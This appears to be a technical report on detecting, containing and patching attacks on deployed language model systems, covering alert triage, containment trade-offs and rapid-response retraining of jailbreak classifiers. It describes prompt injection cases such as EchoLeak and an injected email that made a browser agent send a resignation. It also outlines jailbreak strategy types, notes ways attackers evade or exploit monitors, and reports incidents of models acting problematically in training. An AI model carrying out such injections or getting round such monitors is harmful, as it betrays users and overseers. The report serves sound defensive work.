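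Detectors tend to perform worse on attacks unlike those in their training data. Swanda and colleagues base much of their case for rapid response on this weakness, but they cite earlier research rather than measuring it themselves. Nasr and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their tests, adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones against every detector. However, the adaptive attackers were trying to beat the detectors, so an attack that is merely unfamiliar may be easier to catch.

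In Google DeepMind's tests on requests for help with hacking, existing jailbreaks also succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method, according to the *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

Reviewer models may handle new attacks better than probes because they work from written instructions and a general understanding of harm. The misuse Anthropic found through self-assessment supports this. OpenAI also found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model it compared, caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other versions of GPT-5.6. Part of the advantage came from the instructions, which OpenAI had tuned for Sol. OpenAI gave no detection rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

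A company can measure how much accuracy its detector loses on newer attacks by training it on attacks from before July, for example, and testing it on later ones. The more common method of splitting one collection at random puts near copies of the same attack into both halves, which makes the detector look better than it is. The company has to repeat the test because attackers adapt once they learn how the monitors work.

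Testing on real traffic takes much longer. OpenAI warns that rare failures may require prolonged observation. A company with 10,000 sessions a month would encounter a technique that appears in one session in a million about once every eight years. A company of that size cannot learn about rare attacks from its own records, so it has to rely on warnings from developers, security firms and other customers.

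## From alert to containment

Most alerts a security team receives are false, even if its detector is very accurate, because attacks are rare among ordinary sessions. The team has to find the real attacks and stop them quickly without cutting off too many innocent users.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector therefore raises 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real attacks, is just under 1%. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes about 1,680 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 210 analysts.

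The company can add a second stage, as in the cascades described earlier. Suppose a stronger reviewer model keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Analyst time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| With a second stage | 86 | 100 | 46% | 31 hours |
| With a second stage that makes similar mistakes | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 181 hours |

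The figure of 31 hours assumes that the two stages err independently. But both may wrongly flag the same harmless session, such as a novelist's detailed questions about poisons. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions may wrongly flag far more of the harmless sessions that the detector has already flagged. If it keeps 10% of the false alerts, as in the last row, the company needs about 23 analysts instead of four.

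*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) described this problem for ordinary computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 makes a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, about 98% are false. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% only lowers precision from 66% to 58%.

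Axelsson admitted that his numbers were assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any rare event. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. He also believed that a security officer who kept seeing false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

Ignoring alerts would make the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. A simple policy of this kind would be to act only on an account's second alert. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from a million accounts with ten sessions each. About 10,000 accounts would have at least one false alert in a day, but only about 45 would have two or more if the errors were independent. Some errors would not be independent, because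 a nurse who often asks about overdoses may trigger the detector every day. Waiting for a second alert also fails to stop any attacker who needs only one session.

### Published alert volumes

OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents reports roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts. At ten minutes each, one analyst would need about four weeks to review them. The agents worked for OpenAI's own staff, so these figures are a poor guide to the workload at a public service with millions of users.

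In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and counts incidents rather than alerts, so it is not comparable with the 1,000 conversations from March. Some of the incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Some attempts failed, and most had caused no known real-world harm.

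Mills points out that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. For example, if something went wrong in 5% of 400,000 runs, there would be 20,000 incidents. If each took one working day to investigate, the work would occupy 80 people for a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had not been as fast as it would have liked. He said staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so people can read only a tiny part of logs this large and must rely on software to choose which part.

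### Triage

Triage usually starts with grouping alerts that have the same cause. If a malicious email reaches 300 employees and every assistant that reads it raises an alert, analysts who review the alerts one at a time, at ten minutes each, will need 50 hours. If software groups the alerts by the email's identifier, one analyst can judge the email once and then check which assistants acted on it. But if the groups are too broad, an analyst who dismisses 300 alerts about a harmless newsletter may also dismiss an alert about an attack that the software put in the same group.

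The team then judges severity. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has responders first confirm that the case is a security incident and classify the attack. They estimate how far the attack has spread, which users and data it affects, and its impact on the business, and then assign a priority.

A classifier's score is a poor guide to priority because it estimates how likely an attack is, not how much damage it could do. An injected instruction to send files is urgent if the assistant can send email and mostly harmless if it cannot. Microsoft likewise warns that severity is hard to reduce to a number, since wrong medical information is more serious than a wrong answer about trivia. It adds that if a company's incident categories don't include a harm such as dangerous instructions, staff will file those cases under "other" and lose useful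 information.

For the most urgent cases, the system pages whoever is on duty, at any hour. A company should reserve paging for attacks that could do their damage before an analyst would normally read the alert, because people who get too many false alarms at night will start to ignore them.

The remaining alerts wait in a queue, and a team with little spare time clears it slowly after a busy day. In the example with two stages, the alerts take 31 hours of work a day, and four analysts working eight hours each have 32. If the number of alerts doubles for one day, the analysts will need about four weeks to catch up. A fifth analyst would cut this to less than three days. A company that hires just enough analysts for an average day should expect long detection times after any surge.

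An analyst needs evidence to judge an alert. Software can attach the employee's request, the text that the assistant read, and the tool call with its recipient. Without these, the analyst spends much of the ten minutes searching logs. CoSAI suggests using AI to gather the information, but warns that attackers may also target AI tools used in an investigation. Instructions in an email that took over the assistant might also influence a model that summarises the case. CoSAI therefore suggests isolated environments for such tools. The analyst should also be able to open the original records.

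The analyst may also have to work out whether the problem lies in the AI system. If a file was sent to an unknown address, the cause could be an injected instruction or ordinary malware on the employee's laptop, and different teams usually handle the two. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), written for security practitioners without deep knowledge of generative AI, gives criteria for telling AI incidents from other cyber incidents at each layer of the system.

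Finally, the analyst closes the alert as false, confirms an attack or asks for more information. A request for more information should have a time limit, because the attack may continue while everyone waits for an answer.

### Who may stop a system

The person who recognises an attack often has no authority to stop it. An analyst on night duty may hesitate to switch off a tool that the sales department needs, especially if most earlier alerts were false. CoSAI gives an example of assigning this authority in advance. The incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out the decision. The commander consults legal and compliance staff and informs the communications team. Reaching a lawyer at night could take hours, so a company should decide beforehand whether the commander may act first and consult afterwards.

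CoSAI bases its framework on the third revision of NIST's incident response guide, which treats governance as part of incident response. For AI systems, CoSAI takes this to include deciding who may deploy new model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). This decision also affects containment, because returning to an older model may require the same permission.

A company also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such rule, OpenAI's 30-minute limit from August 2026. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the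 flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

News reports made the rule sound stricter. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* said responders were "required" to pause the activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the procedures call for them to pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

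OpenAI's wording allows more delay. The 30-minute alert time is a target, and it starts only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be long after the activity began. The pause rule covers only the highest-priority alerts, and people still have to carry out the pause. In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools.

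The rule makes sense for training runs. A false alarm wastes OpenAI's time and computing power, but no customer loses a service, and engineers can usually restart a run from a saved copy. A hospital that paused its assistant whenever an alert went unresolved for 30 minutes might do more harm than the attacks. It could instead default to a milder action, such as blocking outgoing messages until someone has reviewed the alert.

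### Containment actions

Containment should stop the attack while disrupting as few innocent people as possible. The table lists six actions from least to most disruptive, with rough times for a company that has prepared them.

| Action | Speed | Reversibility | Who suffers if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | Seconds | The user can start again but may lose unfinished work | One user, for a few minutes |
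| Suspend an account | Seconds to minutes | Easy, once someone has reviewed the case | One user, possibly for a whole day |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, though some access may last until it expires | Staff must issue new credentials and update every program that used the old ones | Everyone who depends on those credentials |
| Remove a tool | Minutes | Easy to switch back on | Every user whose work needs the tool |
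| Roll back a version | Minutes to hours | Possible, but newer data may not work with the older version | All users, who lose improvements and may get old faults back |
| Take the service down | Minutes | Restarting is simple, but the company cannot recover lost business | Everyone |

The best action depends on the attack. Ending a session hardly slows someone who is jailbreaking a chatbot, because they can open another. Suspending the account stops them but does little against a prompt injection, for which removing the tool works better. If an attacker has stolen an employee's password, the company should change the password and end all open sessions, since the attacker may still be logged in.

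Rolling back is useful mainly when a recent update caused the weakness. If the older version follows the same injected instruction, users lose the update's improvements and the attack still works. Natanzi and Tang list the lack of any way to roll back among the weaknesses of deployed systems. A company can't easily add one during an attack because it needs to have kept the older version and its settings.

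CoSAI recommends more targeted actions for particular kinds of systems. An assistant that searches a document collection can stop using a suspicious source while the rest of the collection stays available. For an assistant with memory, responders can reset the memory and isolate its sessions. They can also limit the rate of requests or add an emergency filter for suspicious prompts. These measures often harm fewer users than removing a tool, but responders need to know more about the attack to choose one.

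Some of these actions destroy evidence. If an attacker has stored a false bank account number in an assistant's memory, clearing the memory removes the number and possibly the record of where it came from. CoSAI wants responders to make forensic copies before containment, including of the model's weights and its document index. Copying a large index could take hours, during which the attack would continue. Responders can avoid most of this conflict by first taking a step that deletes nothing, such as suspending the account or switching off a tool, and clearing the memory only after copying it.

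Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage. An agent stopped while moving a folder may leave half the files in each place, and messages already waiting on the mail server may still go out after someone switches off the mail tool. Responders should check what the agent had started and finish or undo it by hand.

A simple calculation helps to decide when an alert justifies an action. Let q be the chance that the alert is real, H the harm that the action prevents if it is, and C the cost of the action if the alert is false. Acting is worthwhile when

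q × H > (1 − q) × C

In the example with 10 million sessions, acting on every alert from the detector alone is worthwhile only if H is more than about 105 times C. After the second stage, H needs to be only about 1.2 times C. Suppose that suspending an innocent user costs the company $20 and that suspending an attacker prevents $1,000 of harm, 50 times as much. The company should then wait for the second stage and suspend every account the second stage flags. If taking the service down costs $500,000, a single alert from the second stage would justify doing so only if the attack threatened nearly $600,000 of harm.

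### Automatic and human containment

Software can end a session within a second of an alert, while a person may not read the alert for half an hour. If an attack can do its damage within a minute, only an automatic response has a chance of containing it. But people can use information that the software lacks. An analyst might know, for example, that an unfamiliar address belongs to the company's new auditors.

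Automatic containment can also repeat the same mistake far more often than an analyst could. If the company in the example suspended an account after every detector alert, it would wrongly suspend around 10,000 accounts a day. Most of those users would complain, and someone would have to review each case, so the company would save its analysts little time.

Attackers can also exploit automatic containment by triggering it on purpose. Axelsson expected that attackers would increasingly target intrusion detection systems themselves. Suppose a company automatically suspends any account whose assistant reads a flagged email. An attacker could lock out the company's staff by sending every employee a message that sets off the detector, without having to get past any other defence.

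Companies can reduce this risk by having the automatic response quarantine the email and leave the account open, so that an attacker gains almost nothing from a false alarm. They can also set a limit, such as 20 automatic suspensions an hour, above which a person has to decide. An attacker might deliberately use up the limit before the real attack, so companies should have a fallback, such as holding all messages to outside addresses until someone has looked at the alerts. Employees would find this annoying, but they could continue with most of their work.

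Automatic containment may also fail. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes about a model in training, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. If this was a highest-priority alert, the pause came roughly two hours later than OpenAI's rule allows. Fast detection helped little because nobody stopped the run promptly after the switch failed.

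For most companies, it makes sense to automate actions that affect one session or account and are easy to undo, and to leave wider actions to people. The calculation above supports this, because the harm from a false alarm rises steeply towards the bottom of the table. Decisions left to people should still have a deadline and a default, or the attack may continue because the right manager is unavailable. If T is too short for a person to decide and the attack could do severe harm, the company may have to automate even a disruptive action or permanently remove the tool.

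Both kinds of containment need practice. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with technical drills in which staff test and time containment procedures. In a useful drill, the person on night duty would switch off a tool in a test system and check the logs to confirm that the tool calls have stopped. The company should repeat the drill after major software changes, since an update can break a kill switch without anyone noticing until the next attack.

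## Patching a language model system after an attack

Suspending an attacker's account doesn't stop the technique from working. The attacker can paste a jailbreak into a new account or post it on a forum, and a malicious email still works on the next colleague who receives it. The team therefore also needs to patch the system. Some patches stop only exact copies of the attack, while others stop every attack of its kind.

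### Types of fix

In this example, the assistant followed instructions in an email and sent documents to an outside address. The team has switched off the mail tool and wants to switch it back on. The team could make one or more of the changes below. The times are rough estimates for a team that has prepared.

| Fix | Time | What it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text signature | Hours | Copies and close variants of the email | Attackers can reword it |
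| Lower blocking threshold | Minutes | Attacks that scored just below the old threshold | More false refusals on every subject |
| Changed prompt | Hours | Some similar attacks, unreliably | The model may behave differently in other tasks |
| Retrained classifier | A day to several weeks | Many variants of the technique | It may start blocking harmless requests it used to allow |
| Removal of a tool permission | Minutes | Every attack that needs the tool | Employees lose the tool |
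| Retrained model | Weeks or months | Many techniques, without a guarantee | Only the model's developer can usually do it |
| Repair to ordinary software | Days to months | Every attack that depends on the same flaw | Other routes stay open |

A text signature is a rule that matches particular patterns in text. Cisco writes its signatures for YARA, a tool that security analysts originally used to classify malware. One rule can combine several patterns, for example to flag an email only if the email contains both a certain phrase and an encoded passage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, warns that such rules may fail against techniques that depart from known patterns, and says that trained classifiers generalise better.

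Lowering the classifier's threshold helps only if the attack already scored as somewhat suspicious. If a malicious email scored 0.65 and the company blocks everything above 0.7, lowering the threshold to 0.6 stops the email. If it scored 0.1, the company would have to block much of its ordinary mail to catch it. Changing the prompt is also easy, but Nasr and colleagues got past prompt-based defences more than 95% of the time.

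A rule in ordinary software is reliable but can be narrow. A rule that stops the client from sending files to unapproved addresses won't stop an email from making the assistant delete files.

The quickest fixes are mostly weak or disruptive, so it makes sense to use several in sequence. The team could keep the mail tool off for an hour while it writes a signature, retrain the classifier over the next few days, and remove the signature once the client has the new rule.

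### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues introduced the idea of blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and tested it in November 2024. They noted that people had publicly broken even the strongest defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers get better at repairing defences instead of trying to build one that never fails.

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six attack strategies. In one, an attacking model keeps revising a request until it works. The others hide the request inside another task, ask the model to add a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers, lead up to the request over several messages, or write it in code. The researchers ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce examples that a defender might observe, and on another 100 for testing. They used a third set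 of 100 to test an altered version of each strategy, for example with a different code or added misspellings.

The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked the user's input before it reached each model.

The defender first multiplies the examples. A language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using these variants:

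| Method | How it works | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes matching rules and revises any that flag harmless prompts | Well on the same strategies, much worse on altered ones |
| Retrained classifier | Llama Guard trains on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts | Best on both |
| Similarity formula | A simple formula separates attacks from harmless prompts using numerical summaries of the text | Much worse on altered strategies |
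| Examples for the classifier | Llama Guard sees the five most similar known attacks with each new input | Lost less on altered strategies |
| Added instructions | The system appends a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered strategies, but gained little from extra variants |

After retraining on one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered ones. Text patterns cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, which supports using them as a first response.

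Across both kinds of test, the retrained classifier's average attack success rate was 12% without the variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. When there were fewer variants, the researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than more training. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

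This approach depends on the defender noticing successful attacks afterwards. In the experiments, another model judged which inputs had produced harmful answers, and the researchers treated its judgments as correct. A real defender will miss some jailbreaks and cannot patch against a strategy it has never noticed. The benchmark also counts examples rather than hours, so it does not measure how quickly a company could carry out these steps.

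Peng and colleagues also chose the altered strategies in advance, so nobody probed the repaired classifier for new weaknesses. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may design attacks around it.

Every method raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts, though the retrained classifier raised it only slightly. That small increase may be an underestimate, because the classifier had trained on prompts from the same collection of real ChatGPT conversations that the researchers used to measure refusals. Some of the generated variants were also poor. One was supposed to ask for bomb instructions but asked how to make a community warning device from household items. A classifier that learns to treat this as an attack might refuse harmless questions about emergencies.

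### Later tests of rapid response

The best evidence that rapid response can work outside a benchmark comes from Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen that sells a guardrail for language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated that guardrail since April 2026. Staff first spend about two hours confirming a new threat and describing it with at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts in five hours, software checks them and selects the most useful in three, and the classifier retrains in six. The whole process takes 16 hours, though two of the six updates described in detail needed a further training stage and took 24 hours.

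Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each threat and could handle three or four a month. In two months, the new system handled 14 of 15 threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the training prompts were weak in that language.

The updates also improved detection of attacks from outside Sangfor's own traffic. Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail on three jailbreak techniques, using a published version of each that it had not trained on. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses attacks or flags harmless text. After six updates, the guardrail's scores rose from 75, 82 and 71 to 94, 97 and 92.

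These are the company's own figures, and the 16 hours are counted from when staff confirm the threat, so a jailbreak could have worked for weeks before then. The total also seems to leave out release review, which Ming and colleagues name as one of the things that now determine how long a patch takes.

Sangfor still has difficulty noticing attacks, the step that Peng and colleagues took for granted. Staff learn about new jailbreaks from customers, their own testing, recent papers and security forums. To find harmful subjects that nobody has named yet, software looks for conversations unlike the training data and reports them once they form a group of at least 30. An attacker who needs only five conversations would not produce a large enough group to be reported.

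*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposed a guardrail that updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it, it never learned to block two new kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary and didn't trigger an update. It updated for the other four threats, sometimes faster than Sangfor's system, but ended up less accurate than that system on all six.

Attackers who adapt are another problem. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two existing defences against software that keeps developing new jailbreak strategies. The software's attacks succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 97.9% with Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% with SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules for each request. Both defences stayed the same throughout the test, so the result is a good argument for updating them. It also suggests that the 15-fold improvement on altered strategies would shrink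 once attackers started working against the new classifier.

One answer is to train against an attacker that adapts. *DARWIN* (2026) does this continuously, and its guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 100% on this measure, so a company would also need to know how many harmless requests *DARWIN*'s guardrail refuses.

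Newer systems differ in how much of the update process they automate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its knowledge of attacks weekly or monthly from published datasets and research papers, with no human involvement. This may suit techniques that researchers publish, but it would miss a jailbreak that circulates privately. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update, partly so that attackers cannot feed the system misleading examples. That protection seems worth two hours of staff time.

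### Cisco's release pipeline

A patch can do more damage than the attack if it blocks legitimate customers. Swanda and colleagues say that security vendors have repeatedly broken their customers' systems with bad updates, and they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Cisco's pipeline tries to get a new protection out quickly without causing an accident of this kind:

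1. Every night, software collects reports of new attacks, removes duplicates and summarises the rest. Analysts can add other reports and Cisco's own research.
2. The software gives each item a priority score. Items above a threshold go to an analyst, and the rest go into an archive.
3. A language model drafts a report on the threat, including its likely impact and whether a signature could detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the source and looks for existing protection.
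4. The analyst writes a signature that is specific enough to avoid most false alarms.
5. Software runs the signature on all the prompts in Cisco's database, and staff inspect every change in what the system would flag.
6. The full guardrail, with the new signature, scans a large set of prompts in a test environment. It reuses stored classifier scores, so this is fairly quick.
7. The new version can run silently beside the live one. This is optional for signatures and standard for classifiers.
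8. Customers move to the new version gradually.
9. If something goes wrong, Cisco sends them back to the old version.

The priority score is

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of implementation. The score ranges from 0 to 5. Suppose a new research paper describes a prompt injection against a leading model, with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4. Its score is (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 3.7. If a trusted security firm with S = 5 reported the same attack, the score would be about 4.7. With a threshold of 4, the paper would go into the archive and the firm's report would go to an analyst.

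The formula's E term covers how easily someone could carry out an attack, but oddly, it also rises if a signature could detect the attack. This directs analysts to threats they can deal with quickly, but it gives a lower score to attacks with no recognisable wording, which may be more dangerous.

Rollback is simple because Cisco never edits a version after releasing it. The old version stays in place, so Cisco can return to it by sending a customer's requests there again. But this also removes the new protection, so the attack will work until Cisco corrects the patch.

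Swanda and colleagues report neither measured response times nor the number of attacks the pipeline has stopped. The only release time they give is "several days to weeks" for a new classifier or new decision logic. They expect signatures to be much faster, but a threat that enters through the nightly collection waits 12 hours on average before anyone scores it. Their paper is a useful description of how to release a patch safely, but it contains no evidence that Cisco's patches arrive before an attack spreads.

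### Searching for attacks in advance

A developer can also look for new attacks itself and patch its system against them before anyone else finds them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating cycle of this work for the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages, click and type for the user.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding the attacker when an injection succeeded. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

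In one attack it found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation.

OpenAI trains new versions of the Atlas agent against the attacks that still succeed. It also uses records of these attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards. By December 2025, it had given all Atlas users a newly trained agent after its attacker found a new class of prompt injections. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a technique, it can feed that technique into the same process.

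An attack that OpenAI finds first has no victim and no detection time, which is an advantage over waiting for an incident. It is unclear how often OpenAI finds the attacks that outsiders will use. OpenAI says its attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, but it does not give success rates before and after the update or the time from discovery to release.

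### From report to fix in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants have taken months to repair. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, which the startup Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then collect private data and leak it without the employee clicking anything.

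Aim told Microsoft about the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The repair took five months, which Aim cofounder Adir Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

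Gruss attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty. It took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Willison (2025), however, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both may be right, since a familiar type of attack can still be new to the team that has to fix it.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a chain of steps that got past Microsoft's injection classifier and its removal of links, among other defences. Blocking any one step would have stopped that email, but an attacker could have looked for another way past the same defence. This may be why the April fix was not enough.

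A second flaw, Reprompt, took about as long to patch. According to The Next Web, the security firm Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Reprompt affected Copilot Personal and required one click from the victim. Patching it did not protect a related product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis later used the same pattern against that product's Enterprise Search feature, which was supposed to have stronger guardrails, and called the new flaw SearchLeak.

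Microsoft published its record of SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June 2026. The record classifies the flaw as command injection, a type of software weakness much older than language models. Repairing the surrounding software can be the right fix even when the attack passes through the model.

Two intervals for one company's products are too few to average, and people tend to publicise the flaws that took longest to fix. The intervals also aren't comparable with Sangfor's 16 hours, which covers retraining one small classifier. Still, a company that buys such an assistant should be prepared for a known flaw to remain unfixed for months.

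A long repair is less dangerous while the vulnerability is secret. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions, so few other people were likely to find EchoLeak by accident. Aim also waited for the final fix before publishing. If a jailbreak is already on a public forum, attackers can use it while the developer is still working on a fix.

### Testing for false refusals and regressions

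A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. For example, a patch can make a guardrail block harmless requests or miss an attack it used to catch.

Signatures are more predictable than classifiers, but their errors add up. Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day and each signature wrongly matches one request in 100,000. One signature would cause 100 false refusals a day, and 200 signatures that match different requests would cause 20,000. The company should therefore retire a signature once a classifier or a software repair covers the same technique.

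A test on old traffic reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If a signature matches none of 100,000 harmless prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 false refusals a day for this company. A silent trial on a full day's traffic would reveal most of these errors before they affected customers.

The patch also has to stop the attack. If an injected email works one time in twenty, it must fail 59 times in a row after the patch before the team can be 95% confident that the patch has lowered that rate at all, and those runs test only one wording of the email.

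Retraining can reduce false refusals as well as increase them. Before its update, Sangfor's guardrail blocked 67% of harmless prompts in the company's role-play test because it treated role-play itself as suspicious. After the update, it blocked 1.7% of them and still caught about 98% of the attacks. In the gambling test, detection rose from 43% to 99% and false refusals fell from 18% to 1.5%.

The harmless half of the training data probably explains much of this success. For gambling, it consisted of prompts on the same subject with a legitimate purpose, such as discouraging people from gambling. If the harmless prompts had all been on unrelated subjects, the classifier could have learned to block every mention of poker. The balance of prompts also matters, since false refusals in the gambling test rose to 8.8% when Ming and colleagues kept only the prompts that were difficult for the old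 guardrail.

Sangfor's software releases an update only if the update scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If the update scores below 90 on the new threat, the software generates new training data. Any other result leads to an extra training stage, and after two failures the software refers the case to staff. Each update starts again from the original base model with all the accumulated data, so Sangfor can discard a bad version without its faults carrying over to the next one.

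The five-point limit applies only to the drop from one version to the next, so the guardrail could in principle lose almost five points on an old threat at every update and still pass. This did not happen over the six updates, and the score for the first threat stayed between 95 and 97. On one general safety benchmark, the score fell from 78 to 74 with the fourth update and recovered to 77 by the sixth. A company could guard against slow decline by also comparing each version's score with the best earlier one.

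Natanzi and Tang list insecure updates as one weakness of deployed systems. Someone who can alter a patch before its release can switch off a protection for every customer at once, so a company should check who approved an update and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Attackers' variants

After a patch, some attackers will change their technique until it works again. A patch that lasts only a few days can still be worth having, but its value depends on how quickly the team notices the next variant.

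In an invented example, attackers need five days to find a working variant after each patch. The 65 hours in the table is the midpoint of the range for Sangfor's old manual process.

| Time to notice the variant | Time to patch it | Share of time that a variant works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 12% |
| None | 65 hours | 35% |
| 10 days | 16 hours | 68% |
| 10 days | 65 hours | 72% |

The faster process cuts the exposure by about two thirds if the team notices each variant at once, but it barely helps if noticing takes ten days. A team that takes that long should improve its detection before it spends money on automatic retraining.

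A broader patch helps in either case because it makes the next variant harder for attackers to find. If they needed 20 days instead of five, the 68% in the table would fall to 35%. This is a good reason to follow a signature with a retrained classifier, and then with a software repair if one is possible.

The example treats all attackers as one group that shares its discoveries immediately. In practice, many people only copy published jailbreaks and give up when those stop working, so a narrow patch may stop most attempts but do little against the most capable attackers.

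### Open-weight models

When a company runs a model or an assistant on its own servers, it can patch every user's version at once. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that Microsoft had already fully dealt with the flaw and that users did not need to do anything.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version after an attack, but it cannot patch or recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install the update and can keep using an old jailbreak or remove the model's refusals altogether. Rapid response therefore offers almost no protection against misuse of these copies, and the developer has to decide before release which capabilities are acceptable.

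A company that uses an open-weight model in its own assistant controls the copy that its employees use, so it can install a new version, retrain a guardrail or restrict a tool without waiting for a supplier. Sangfor built its guardrail on a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, so it can retrain the whole classifier in six hours.

The company has to keep track of its copies of the model. If three departments have each installed it separately, a fix in one leaves the other two exposed, and no supplier will update them automatically. Attackers can also download the same model or guardrail and practise on it in private. Retraining the guardrail on private examples makes this practice less useful, because the attackers' copy no longer behaves like the company's.

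## Measuring detection and response time

Two companies can report very different response times for the same attack because they start and stop the clock at different events. A response time is not much use unless readers know which events were used.

### What each measure counts

In the first example, an assistant opened a malicious email at 10:00 and began sending documents to an outside address. Software raised an alert at 10:05, an analyst recognised the attack at 10:30 and switched off the mail tool at 10:40, and a patch followed three days later. Suppose the analyst first opened the alert at 10:25. Each measure below is the time between two of these events, averaged over many incidents.

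| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect (MTTD) | The attack starts | The defender recognises it | 30 minutes |
| Mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) | Software raises an alert | Someone starts work on it | 20 minutes |
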